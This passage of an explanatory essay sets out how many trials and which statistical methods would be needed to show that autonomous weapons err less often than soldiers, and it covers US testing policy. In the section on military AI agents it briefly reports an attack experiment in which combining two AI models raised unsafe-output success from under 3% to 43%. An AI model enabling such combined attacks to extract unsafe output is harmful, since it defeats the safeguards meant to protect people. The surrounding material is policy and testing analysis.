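Testers can avoid both problems by staging the scenes, since they then know which trucks are dummies. But staged scenes may differ from those in war. With real scenes, somebody may have to visit the place afterwards to check what was there, or find another source, such as a second drone that saw the vehicle close up.

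With pairing, investigators can find out which is better by checking only the cases where the person and the machine disagree. When there are only two possible answers, exactly one of them is wrong in each of these cases. There would be about 55 disagreements in the 3,700 cases, which is a realistic number of site visits. Investigators would miss mistakes made by both, so they would not learn how often either was wrong.

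### Running the machine silently

An army could run the software alongside human operators during real operations instead of on old recordings. The software would receive the same video as the operators and record what it would have attacked, but it would not control anything. This would test it against the current enemy, where the army is fighting, without adding risk to civilians. At the rate of Ukraine's confirmed drone hits in June 2026, crews would generate 3,700 cases in about 13 hours, although the trial would also need cases in which the crew held fire.

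When the software would have attacked but the crew holds fire, the disagreement is a potential wrongful engagement by the machine, and it is the kind investigators are least likely to resolve. The vehicle drives away, and perhaps nobody ever learns whether it was a farmer's van. If the crew fires and the software would have held back, the wreck may show which was right.

Recorded and silent trials can both miss rare situations. If something happens once in 10,000 cases, a trial of 3,700 has only a 31% chance of including it. Testers can add more examples of it and give each one less weight, as in importance sampling, but they again need to know how often the situation occurs. If all 3,700 images came from one village on one afternoon, they would count as far fewer independent cases.

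### Judging and acting

Even with perfect answers, a trial on recordings tests judgment apart from action. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that a fixed recording can't show how a vehicle's actions affect what it sees next. A drone that turns towards a truck may get a better view of it, or lose sight of children behind it. An unsure soldier can wait, move closer or ask someone on the radio, but not in a trial that requires an answer from one video.

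Soldiers judging recordings at a desk also have little reason to feel the fear and anger that Arkin thought would put them at a disadvantage in combat. A machine that lost such a trial might therefore still do better than soldiers in a firefight, while a win would show better recognition but not whether the machine would use more restraint.

An army could test more of the targeting process by sending soldiers and machines in turn through the same staged village, with actors and harmless ammunition. The testers would know who was playing a civilian, and both the soldiers and the machines would have to act on their judgments. But if each group made 40 independent judgments a day, it would take about three months to reach 3,700 per group, and the soldiers would know that nobody was trying to kill them.

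## What prior knowledge and system design can add

Engineers have evidence about a weapon before its trials begin. They have checked the design and tested the parts, and they may have years of experience with a similar weapon. If that evidence is good, an army should need fewer trials. Software engineers have argued for decades about how many fewer, mostly for aircraft controls and nuclear reactors.

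### Two results from 1993

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers civil aircraft software that must fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. Such a program would run for about 10 billion hours between failures, so testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would still take 114 years.

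Fixing faults as they are found doesn't help enough. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended this trend and found that the program would meet the aircraft target after 23 fixes, but that finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a person should believe after watching a system run without failing. For someone who starts with no opinion about its failure rate, the chance that a system with *t*₀ failure-free hours will run for another *t* hours without failing is:

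*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another million is about 0.1%. If a system must have an even chance of running for a million hours without a failure, and the test lasts only 1,000, the tester must already believe the system is that reliable before the test begins. The same formula applies to engagements. After 300 without an error, the chance of another 300 is 50%, and the chance of another 3,000 is 9%.

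These results concern failure rates far below those that matter in most comparisons with soldiers. If people err once in 100 engagements, testing a machine against them is expensive but possible. Ashmore (2014), writing at Britain's defence laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though doing so is probably not practical in every case.

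The 1993 results matter more for rare disasters, such as a fault that makes every copy of a weapon attack the wrong targets on the same day. An army would need 30,000 days, or 82 years, without such a disaster to show by testing alone that it happens on fewer than one day in 10,000.

### A cautious way to use prior belief

A Bayesian calculation normally starts with a complete prior, which gives a probability for every possible error rate. Hardly anyone knows enough to justify one, and when a test produces few errors or none, the invented details can decide the answer. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask the tester for much less. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, needs only three numbers:

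- the error rate *ε* that the developers were aiming for
- the tester's confidence *θ*, before the trial, that the system meets this goal
- the lowest error rate that any such system could have.

Many different priors fit these numbers, and the method uses the one that is least favourable to the system.

Suppose the tester wants to show that the error rate is below *p*, and the system gets through *n* trials without an error. The least favourable prior then allows only two possibilities. With probability *θ*, the system has only just met its goal and errs at the rate *ε*. Otherwise its error rate is just above *p*, which makes it as hard as possible to distinguish from an acceptable system. Bayes' theorem gives the confidence that the rate is below *p*:

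*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

Setting this to 95% and solving for *n* gives:

*n* ≈ ln(19 × (1 − *θ*) / *θ*) / (*p* − *ε*)

In the paper's driving example, *p* is the human death rate, the goal is a rate 100 times lower, and the tester is 90% confident that the car meets the goal. The odds that it does are therefore 9 to 1 before the test, and they have to reach 19 to 1. A car that meets the goal has a 99% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, while a car barely worse than people has a 47% chance. Driving that far without a death slightly more than doubles the odds, which is enough, so the test takes 69 million miles instead of RAND's 275 million.

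A tester who was 10% confident at the start would need 476 million miles. One who was 50% confident would need about as many miles as RAND calculated.

Suppose, again for illustration, that people err once in 100 engagements and a weapon's developers are aiming for one error in 1,000. Under the zero-failure bound, showing that the weapon errs less often than people would require about 300 engagements without an error.

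| Confidence before the trial that the weapon meets its goal | Error-free engagements needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 570 |
| 50% | about 330 |
| 80% | about 170 |
| 90% | 83 |
| 95% | 0 |

The last row needs no trial because the tester already believes what the trial was supposed to show. The row above it is more tempting but perhaps more dangerous, because a weapon no better than soldiers would get through its 83 engagements without an error 43% of the time, compared with 5% for 300 engagements. The shorter trial is enough only if such a weapon really was unlikely before testing.

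Three decades after the first paper on this problem, Strigini (2025) wrote in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that strong claims are still hard to prove, and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it. The method also can't support a claim more ambitious than the developers' goal, however long the trial. If the goal was one error in 1,000, no number of perfect engagements will show one in 2,000, because the prior gives no reason to believe the rate is that low.

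### What an error does to the calculation

Once errors occur, conservative Bayesian inference requires much more evidence. Zhao and colleagues considered a car that had killed 43 people, about as many as a car 20% safer than human drivers would be expected to kill over 5 billion miles. Supporting the claim that the car is 20% safer would take those 5 billion miles under the classical calculation, about 6.4 billion under two standard Bayesian priors, and 79 billion under conservative Bayesian inference.

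This happens because the least favourable prior changes. The tester said only that the car probably meets its goal, which allows a prior in which any car that meets the goal is nearly perfect. Such a car would almost never kill anyone, so each death becomes strong evidence that the car being tested does not meet the goal.

The same thing happens with the weapon. Suppose the tester is 90% confident that it meets its goal and thinks no weapon could err less often than once in 100,000 engagements. A single error then raises the number of engagements needed from 83 to about 760, compared with about 470 under the classical calculation. With three errors, the numbers are about 2,100 and 770. If the tester instead puts the lowest possible error rate at one in 10,000, a single error raises the requirement only to about 540. It seems odd that the requirement should depend so much on the assumed error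 rate of the best possible weapon. A tester with evidence that near-perfection is unlikely could add it to the prior and so need fewer engagements.

Zhao and colleagues defend the severity on public safety grounds, since the other methods may contain unnoticed optimistic assumptions. That defence is fair for a car that has killed 43 people, but the severity means that an army can't count on the shorter trial when planning, because even a weapon that errs once in 1,000 engagements has an 8% chance of making at least one error in 83.

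### Where 90% confidence could come from

A manufacturer might point to its earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini give a simple rule for this. If a development method has succeeded in all *n* of its past uses, and the observer started with no opinion about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is:

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

By this rule, 90% confidence takes eight successes in a row. The rule also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and engineers have no agreed way to measure how similar two programs are. For weapons, a success would mean that an earlier weapon had a low error rate in war, so a weapon wouldn't count toward the eight if nobody found out what it hit.

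Zhao and colleagues suggest that simulation and checks of safety subsystems can also provide confidence. Self-driving cars can have a simple backup that stops the car when the main software does something dangerous, and engineers can verify a simple program much more thoroughly than a neural network. A weapon can similarly have a backup that prevents it from firing. This would be a good reason to trust the weapon to avoid errors the backup can recognize, such as firing outside a permitted area, but little reason to trust it not to mistake a farmer's van inside that area for a military target.

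Prior knowledge could also help after a software update. Zhao and colleagues extended their method to a new version of a car, or the same car in a new city. If the tester is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, the old record counts in full for the new version. If the weapon that passed its 83 engagements were updated, a tester who was 99% confident that the update made it no worse would need to see another 24 engagements without an error. At 80% confidence, the tester would need about 220. That is more than the original weapon needed, because the tester had good reason to think the original met its goal but knows only that the new version is probably no worse.

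### Two checks instead of one

Designers can also try to reduce errors by adding a second check. Suppose a weapon fires only if two programs both identify a vehicle as military, and each program wrongly approves one civilian vehicle in 100. If their errors are independent, both will wrongly approve the same civilian vehicle about once in 10,000. Testers could then check each program on a few hundred vehicles instead of testing the pair on 30,000.

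If the errors have a correlation of *ρ*, and each program errs at the rate *p*, the rate at which both err together is:

*ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*) + *p*²

| Correlation between the two programs' errors | Both wrong together |
|---|---|
| 0 | once in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | once in 5,000 |
| 0.1 | once in about 900 |
| 0.6 | once in about 170 |
| 1 | once in 100 |

Programs can fail together even if they have no fault in common. Suppose one civilian vehicle in ten is hard to see, and two programs each get 10% of these hard vehicles wrong and all the others right. Each program then errs on one vehicle in 100 overall. If their errors on the hard vehicles are independent, both are wrong about one hard vehicle in 100, or one vehicle in 1,000 overall. That is ten times the one in 10,000 found by multiplying their overall error rates. Littlewood and Strigini give this variation in difficulty as one reason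 why separately written programs don't fail independently.

Experiments support them. In one that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written to the same specification and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of seven inputs in 10,000, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

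Neural networks may be worse. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated...*, trained pairs of networks to recognize handwritten letters or small pictures of animals and machines. The correlation between their errors ranged from 0.57 to 0.74. Giving the networks in each pair different designs made almost no difference. Training them on different data helped, but not nearly enough. Training them specifically to make different mistakes could remove the correlation, but it made each network less accurate.

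These were small networks that got about 10% to 30% of the pictures wrong, and the researchers call their results preliminary. The errors of a camera and a radar may well be less correlated than those of two networks given the same picture. An army would still have to measure the correlation, and Gottschalk and colleagues show that this takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly, which is roughly 30,000 cases for the two programs in the example.

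A second check can still be worth having. If the two programs' errors have a correlation of 0.1, adding the second cuts the error rate from one in 100 to one in 900, and the army could show that the weapon beats people who err once in 100 with about 470 engagements. It needs fewer engagements because the weapon errs much less often than those people, so it doesn't have to assume that the programs err independently. But either program can also block a correct attack. If each independently rejects 20% of real targets, the pair misses 36%, and a fair comparison would have to allow soldiers to be equally cautious.

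### Claims, evidence and doubts

An army will usually have several kinds of evidence, none of which is enough alone. An assurance case is a structured argument that links claims about a system to the evidence for them. Its main use is to show where the reasoning could fail. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote assurance case templates for Britain's defence laboratory, for autonomous systems that use machine learning. Engineers using them write down "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false or the evidence might not support it, and then have to answer each one or admit that the doubt remains.

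Suppose a weapon intercepts missiles over open sea. The claim that it will rarely attack a civilian aircraft might depend on four others: that it fires only inside a set area, that airliners stay out of that area, that it can distinguish a missile from an aircraft, and that the trials resembled real attacks. The second is open to doubt, because airliners sometimes fly over warships, and the USS Vincennes shot one down at sea.

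Writing the argument out also shows how doubts accumulate. If the army has 95% confidence in each of the four claims, its confidence that all four are true could be as low as 80%. For 95% confidence overall, it would need up to 98.75% in each. Showing an error rate below one in 100 with 98.75% confidence takes about 440 engagements without an error, compared with about 300 for 95% confidence.

A well-organized argument can still be wrong, and a manufacturer has little incentive to look hard for defeaters (reasons to doubt the argument), so someone else should probably do it.

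### Asking less of the weapon

Another option, which Littlewood and Strigini suggest, is to design the surrounding system so that the software doesn't have to be extremely reliable. British nuclear guidelines of the time never assumed that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good its makers thought it was. Plants that needed more safety than that had to get it from separate mechanisms.

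The equivalent for weapons is to limit where, when and against what they can be used. A weapon for general use needs evidence for every combination of terrain and target, while one that only intercepts missiles over open sea needs evidence for only one.

Confining a weapon to one area can also replace evidence about target recognition with evidence that is easier to collect and requires no firing. Suppose an army watches a stretch of sea by radar for 3,000 hours, or about four months, and no civilian ship or aircraft enters it. If the traffic is steady and the hours are independent, the zero-failure bound puts the rate of such visits below one in 1,000 hours. A weapon confined to that area can't attack civilian ships and aircraft more often than they enter it, even if it fires at everything it detects. The army would need other evidence about friendly aircraft, such as those that Patriot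 batteries shot down in 2003. War could also change the civilian traffic.

This kind of evidence supports an upper limit on the weapon's error rate, but it doesn't show that the weapon is better than people. Sailors defending the same empty stretch of sea would also make very few mistakes. If they erred once in 10,000 engagements, it would take 1.4 million engagements to show that a machine made 20% fewer errors. Restricting a weapon to such a setting can therefore make it easier to show that the weapon is safe enough, but harder to show that it is safer than a person.

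### The 2026 review of military AI agents

Armies are now buying systems with much looser limits. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents search intelligence and operational data and offer options to commanders. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing. In August 2026, Richard, Frase and colleagues asked in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* whether existing tests could support such promises. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and worked out what each practice assumes about the system under test.

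The review identifies eight assumptions that testers make, and AI agents weaken all of them. For example, testers usually assume that they can sort situations into groups and test a few from each. In the review's hypothetical example, an agent proposes moving two units, a maintenance unit and one that is protecting the main attack force. Moving the second would leave the attack force exposed an hour before that force moves. A tester could easily put both proposals in the same group and test only the harmless one. An agent also chooses its own sources of information and remembers earlier work, so it may behave differently next week even if nobody has updated it.

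Testing the parts separately doesn't solve this. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers obtained unsafe output from two AI models less than 3% of the time when they attacked either one alone, but 43% of the time when they used the two together.

The review concludes that the public record doesn't support broad claims about how such a system will behave, but that narrower claims are possible if the methods for testing them mature. A developer might show that an agent works within a defined mission, that its behaviour varies between runs by no more than a set amount, or that a separate program blocks forbidden actions before they happen. Evidence for these claims would need to be treated as valid only until a set date.

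The review covers systems that advise commanders and don't fire weapons. It leaves out older kinds of machine learning, such as a munition's image-recognition software, whose behaviour is easier to define. Richard and colleagues studied public documents and interviewed about a dozen experts but ran no tests, and secret programs may have better methods. Still, an autonomous weapon built around an AI agent would have the same problems, and its mistakes would be harder to reverse than a bad suggestion.

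### Whether limits survive a battle

Richard and colleagues doubt that defined limits will work as well in war as they do for self-driving cars. A car company can list the roads, speeds and weather its cars are ready for, and these change slowly. A battlefield is much harder to describe in advance because the front moves, civilians flee along unexpected roads, and the enemy may deliberately create conditions that the tests left out. A weapon could then end up far outside its tested conditions without anyone deciding to use it there.

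Supporters of limits can reply that some limits don't depend on anyone's judgment in battle. A weapon can use its position and clock to block firing outside a set area or after a set time. The program that does this can be small and separate from the target-recognition software, which makes it easier to verify. Testers can also carry a disarmed weapon across the boundary thousands of times to see whether the lock works. These tests cost little, and the correct result is always known.

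This reply seems right about place and time, provided that the weapon's position reading is correct. An enemy could corrupt that reading by faking satellite navigation signals, so the lock would have to block firing whenever the position was in doubt. A mathematical proof that the program never allows firing outside the area wouldn't protect against faked signals, because it would assume correct coordinates.

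Other limits are much harder to enforce. A rule against firing when civilians are present requires the weapon to recognize civilians, which is the ability in question. A boundary around a village can't keep a family from returning to it. Short time limits reduce this danger, since less can change in ten minutes than in two hours, but they remove much of the reason for sending a weapon to search by itself.

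Commanders can also change the limits. If the fighting moves ten miles inland, they will want to enter new coordinates, and the lock will enforce those just as reliably. The months of radar records from the open sea would then provide no evidence about conditions where the weapon was operating.

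## What proof to require before fielding

Suppose, again for illustration, that people make one wrongful engagement in every 100, and that an army has reliable results from 1,000 engagements by a new autonomous weapon. People would have made 10 wrongful engagements on average. The army can conclude with 95% confidence that the weapon is better than people if it made four or fewer, and that it is worse if it made 16 or more. Any number from five to 15 would be inconclusive. A weapon that is 20% better than people would produce a number in that range 89% of the time.

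The army will therefore often have to decide whether to field an autonomous weapon when it doesn't know if the weapon targets more safely than people. The weapon stays in storage if its supporters must prove that it is safer, but the army fields it if opponents must prove that it is less safe. In statistical terms, the two sides disagree about which claim should be the null hypothesis.

### Certification before use

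In Technology and Society, Mary Cummings argues that manufacturers and the armed forces should have to prove that a weapon meant for moving or unexpected targets is "significantly better than humans in similar circumstances". She means better at identifying the target, responding to events during the attack and respecting the rules of engagement. She wants international standards for this, which don't exist yet, and proof that the weapon can resist hacking. She would also end the American policy of protecting weapons makers from liability for battlefield accidents.

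Cummings prefers certification to human control because she thinks human control often achieves little. A pilot deciding whether to fire has little time and information, and needs about half a second to react even when paying perfect attention. People have more meaningful control beforehand, when they choose the targets and the conditions for attacking them. If a weapon proved better than people, she thinks armies would be obliged to use it.

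Cummings believes some weapons already qualify. A Tomahawk cruise missile hits a well-mapped building more accurately than a pilot can, and mistakes happen only when people give it the wrong target, as in the strike on the school in Minab. She also wants strict criteria for selecting targets, and in such a case those would matter far more than any test of the missile.

One objection is that hardly any weapon could pass. Cummings writes that engineers do not know how to test such systems for errors, and showing a small improvement can take many thousands of engagements. The requirement may be more practical if by "significantly" she means "by a wide margin". A certifier could then demand a large advantage and keep the trial to a feasible size, although weapons only slightly better than people would usually fail.

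### The case for prohibition

Supporters of a ban think unverifiable performance should count against a weapon. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) calls it unwise to assume that autonomous weapons will one day comply with the laws of war. Telling a fighter from a civilian can depend on tone of voice, facial expression or body language. An attacker must also weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and no programmer can foresee every situation that will require this judgment.

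Laura Nolan, a software engineer who left Google over its work on Project Maven, told the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) that a target's military value depends on the commander's wider plans, and that a weapon working from a few images has no information about those plans.

Many supporters of a ban would not change their minds even if the weapons made fewer mistakes. According to Human Rights Watch, nobody could properly be held accountable for the remaining mistakes. A machine can't form criminal intent, the commander did not order that particular attack, and the programmer may not have foreseen it. American law also shields manufacturers from many lawsuits. Cummings wants to remove that protection, but Human Rights Watch thinks even compensating victims would not amount to accountability.

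Lord Houghton, a former head of Britain's armed forces, suggested proceeding cautiously and not letting machines make judgments about distinction and proportionality until their ability was "absolutely proven". Christian Enemark, a professor of international relations, replied in his evidence to the Lords that it could never be proven, because he thinks only humans can make these judgments. If he is right, counting wrongful engagements shows how often a machine attacked the right object, but not whether it made the kind of judgment the law requires.

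Critics of this view, whom Human Rights Watch quotes, say it would be wrong to give up real reductions in harm just so that there is always a person to hold accountable. People often escape accountability too. Nearly eight months after the strike on Minab, the Pentagon had not published its findings. But an army that fails to hold its officers responsible could still choose to, and Human Rights Watch worries that with autonomous weapons there may be nobody to charge.

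Human Rights Watch also rejects exceptions for narrow uses. Supporters of cluster munitions once argued that armies could lawfully fire them at a military target in an empty desert. Armies then used them in populated parts of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. This is a good reason to doubt promises about how an army will use a weapon once it has a stockpile. However, militaries have kept some autonomous weapons to narrow uses. The Phalanx gun has defended ships against missiles and aircraft for decades, and its land version is also defensive.

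Some campaigners want a narrower ban. Nolan told the Lords that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was not asking anyone to give up missile defences, and that the main question was whether autonomous weapons should be able to target people. Banning weapons that do so would remove the hardest recognition problem but still allow anti-drone weapons, which have plenty of targets and few civilians nearby.

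### The case for fielding earlier

Defenders of earlier fielding answer that human control has never passed such a test either. Khan and Gopal's survey found that about one strike in five killed civilians in northern Iraq, where people chose the targets. Conroy (2024), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, told a Red Cross conference that some of the most shocking AI-enabled harm in current wars was "meticulously planned and executed by humans in the loop". She thinks autonomous weapons could comply with the law better than people do, but only if governments invest in compliance, and she sees little sign that they are.

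Delay can also lead to more deaths. In a 2017 RAND report on cars, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared allowing self-driving cars once they were 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In most of the scenarios they modelled, the earlier start saved more lives, sometimes hundreds of thousands more over several decades. In the model, the early cars prevented some deaths immediately, and experience on the road made later cars safer.

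This argument is harder to apply to weapons. Kalra and Groves assumed that the cars were already 10% safer than human drivers. Showing that would take about 51 billion miles by the formula in the earlier RAND report. If nobody knows whether a weapon is better or worse than people, fielding it early could cost lives instead of saving them, and experience will improve the weapon only if somebody finds its mistakes.

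Self-driving cars mostly replace trips that people would have driven, but cheap autonomous weapons may lead to attacks that would not otherwise have happened. If the weapons had half the human error rate but the army made three times as many attacks, wrongful engagements would rise by 50%.

### What the rules require now

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article sets no error rate and does not require the weapon to be better than a soldier. Conroy thinks strengthening these legal reviews would be the easiest way to improve compliance with the law, and wants tests that measure a weapon's effects on civilians. Taniel Yusef, another witness before the Lords, pointed out that a weapon whose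 software updates in the field may eventually no longer be the one the lawyers reviewed.

The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews the legality of new weapons under its own policy. Its directive on autonomous weapons also requires rigorous checks of hardware and software and realistic testing. The checks and tests must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as anticipated against an enemy who adapts to it, and that it keeps to the time and area its commander intended. If the weapon can't keep to those limits, it must end the engagement or ask its operator for instructions. The U.S. Department of Defense doesn't define sufficient confidence as a percentage, and the directive doesn't require superhuman performance.

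The previous version, from 2012, said that testing would "ensure" these things. The new wording is softer, as Paul Scharre noted in an annotated copy of the directive from CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank. It is also more realistic, because no finite number of tests can ensure that a weapon will work. It would be more useful if it included a number.

A weapon that works as designed can also do something that nobody wants. Nolan told the Lords a story she had heard from Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT. A navy pilot on a training exercise selected a tube holding a dummy missile and fired. The aircraft's software detected that something was blocking the tube and switched to another, which held a live missile. Switching tubes would have been helpful in combat, but the software could not detect that it was in an exercise.

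Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins, and three must approve them again before fielding. Some weapons are exempt, such as those that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles while an operator supervises. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or likely enemy countermeasures change substantially. The directive also calls for monitoring after fielding to catch changes that require more testing. New reviews and monitoring are sensible ways to deal with outdated records, if the Pentagon applies them.

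Outsiders cannot easily tell whether it does. As of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review, according to a congressional report quoted by Human Rights Watch (2023). In 2023, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for "urgent military need" (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Congress has since required the Pentagon to report and explain any waiver within 30 days, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

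### Learning by fielding

An army could field a weapon without knowing whether it is better than people and withdraw it if it turns out to be worse. Suppose people are known to err once in 100 engagements and the machine really errs twice. With the usual 95% confidence and 80% power, detecting this takes:

*n* = (1.645 × √0.01 + 0.842 × √0.02)² / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 800 engagements

The machine would make about 16 wrongful engagements in that time, eight more than people would have made. The table gives the same calculation for other weapons. The shorter trials would need to be slightly longer under an exact Poisson calculation.

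| Machine's true errors, compared with people's | Engagements needed to detect it | Wrongful engagements by the machine | More than people would have made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% more | 16,500 | 198 | 33 |
| 50% more | 2,900 | 43 | 14 |
| Twice as many | 800 | 16 | 8 |
| Three times as many | 240 | 7 | 5 |

A weapon that targets slightly less safely than people does more harm before anyone detects the problem than a much less safe weapon does. An army can detect a large difference in safety quickly, but it may use a slightly worse weapon for years before noticing.

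If people erred once in 1,000 engagements, it would take 8,000 engagements to detect that an autonomous weapon erred twice as often. The weapon would still have carried out about 16 wrongful engagements by then, eight more than people would have. Lower error rates make the trial longer but no less harmful, because it takes about the same number of errors to detect the difference.

All of these figures assume that investigators find every error. If they find only half of the errors on both sides, detecting a doubling of the error rate takes 1,600 engagements, including 16 extra wrongful ones. If they find every human error but only half of the machine's, the two records will look the same, and the army will probably keep using a weapon that errs twice as often as people do.

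Waiting can also lead to more wrongful engagements. Suppose the machine makes half as many errors as people, and the army runs it alongside its soldiers for 2,000 engagements, without letting it fire, to confirm this. The soldiers would make 20 wrongful engagements where the machine would have made 10, so waiting would lead to 10 extra errors. That is close to the eight extra errors from fielding a machine that turns out to be twice as bad as people. If both cases were equally likely, these numbers alone would hardly favour either policy.

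Other considerations favour waiting. Neither number includes the rare case in which a shared fault makes every copy of the weapon attack the wrong targets. Silent running can also expose a bad weapon without letting it attack anyone, if investigators can find out what it would have hit. Fielding is needed only to learn what silent running can't show, such as how the weapon behaves once it acts on its own judgments.

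Fielding an autonomous weapon as an experiment also raises an ethical objection, because the people living under it, unlike patients in a drug trial, have not agreed to take part. Pedestrians never agreed to share the road with robotaxis either, but their own government can withdraw the permit.

### Staged release and stopping rules

Releasing a weapon in stages limits the harm. After silent running, an army might let the software propose attacks for a person to approve, then allow 100 autonomous engagements in one area, then several hundred, before using the weapon more widely. Each stage would need a rule, set in advance, for when to stop.

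Suppose the army withdraws the weapon if it makes four or more errors in its first 100 autonomous engagements. Under this rule, the army would withdraw a weapon as good as people only 2% of the time. It would withdraw a weapon with a 10% error rate 99% of the time, and one with a 5% error rate about 73% of the time. But it would withdraw one with a 2% error rate only 14% of the time. An early stage like this can prevent a disaster, but subtler problems have to be found in later stages.

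Over the full 800 engagements, the army might withdraw the weapon once it made 13 errors. This rule would catch a weapon that errs twice in 100 engagements about 81% of the time, and would wrongly withdraw one that is as good as people 6% of the time. If the army accepted a 20% chance of withdrawing a good weapon, it would need only about 410 engagements to detect the doubling, and the doubled error rate would cause four extra wrongful engagements during the trial instead of eight.

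It would be foolish to wait for the 800th engagement if errors piled up early, but checking repeatedly creates a problem of its own. Each check is another chance for bad luck to look like a bad weapon, and ten checks at the usual 5% level can roughly triple the number of false alarms. The mathematician Abraham Wald solved this during the Second World War, when he was working on the inspection of American military supplies. His method compares two hypotheses after every trial. Here they are that the weapon errs twice in 100 engagements and that it errs once. After *n* engagements with *e* errors, the first explains the record better than the second by a factor of:

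*L* = 2^*e* × (0.98 / 0.99)^(*n* − *e*)

Every error doubles *L*, and every correct engagement reduces it by about 1%. For the usual confidence and power, the army withdraws the weapon when *L* reaches 16 and ends the test when it falls to 0.21. Ten errors in the first 400 engagements would lead the army to withdraw the weapon, while 154 engagements without an error would end the test in its favour. A weapon that makes errors twice as often as people would stay in the test for about 500 engagements on average and make about five more errors than they would, instead of eight. Passing shows only that a weapon probably doesn't make errors twice as often, so an army worried about smaller differences would have to keep testing.

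A stopping rule can't halt the use of a weapon until investigators have established what its attacks hit. If the weapon made 50 attacks a day and each investigation took 120 days, the army would have made 6,000 attacks before the first result arrived. A weapon that errs in 2 of every 100 attacks would by then have made 120 wrongful engagements, 60 more than people would have made in the same number of attacks. To avoid this, the army would have to pause after each stage until the results were in, which commanders may not accept during a war.

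The stages also have to last long enough to reveal shared faults that appear only on certain days, however quickly the engagements add up.

### American practice in 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon has been moving towards faster fielding. Its January 2026 AI strategy created a Barrier Removal Board. Kane and Chaudhry explain that the board can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements unless a statute imposes them. The strategy also requires the department to adopt new frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, within 30 days of their release. The autonomous weapons directive is a policy, not a statute, so the board might be able to waive the directive's testing requirements.

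Kane and Chaudhry say many of the old barriers were long overdue for removal, but they object that the Pentagon did not build up its capacity to evaluate AI at the same time. They add that rushed testing could defeat its own purpose, because operators will avoid a system if nobody knows how it fails.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already ordered the department's independent testing office, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, cut from 94 people to 46, saying an internal review had found redundant and nonessential functions. Under the department's directive on autonomous weapons, the office judges whether the weapons it oversees have been tested realistically enough and sets the standards for collecting data after fielding. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, wants the Pentagon to modernize its testing and oversight rather than eliminate them.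 He warns that gutting its testing capacity could endanger soldiers and discourage them from adopting AI.

On 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 90-day deadline and requires a review every year. The memorandum calls for eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for rigorous testing, standard methods of evaluation and plans for an AI test range. Kane and Chaudhry note that it does not assign this assurance work to an office or direct money to it.

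A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and former marine, wrote to Hegseth that a hasty revision could lead to friendly fire and harm to civilians. He added that an enemy might trick a poorly tested weapon into attacking an ally so that the ally would expel American forces from its bases. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) says the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons.

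The update was still pending when Tan wrote about it in late July, and the deadline passed on 3 September. The Pentagon had apparently not published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to American policy. A bill in Congress would write some of the 2023 text's testing protocols into law, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The board could then no longer waive those protocols.

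The Pentagon is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programs together. Hegseth announced it on 30 September, and Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports a target of 1 October 2027 for its initial capability. The new command needs authorization from Congress, though according to the memo Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if no legislation comes. Its approved mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" quickly. Many of these will be drones with human pilots, so the command does not necessarily mean more autonomous weapons. None of the milestones Vincent lists concerns testing; they cover guidance to the armed forces, careers in robotics, legal powers and the choice of a commander.

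### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The burden of proof also became an issue in a contract dispute. In January 2026, Hegseth instructed the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Pentagon's response as unprecedented coercion. The department labelled the company a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*, and in May it increased the number of frontier AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight.

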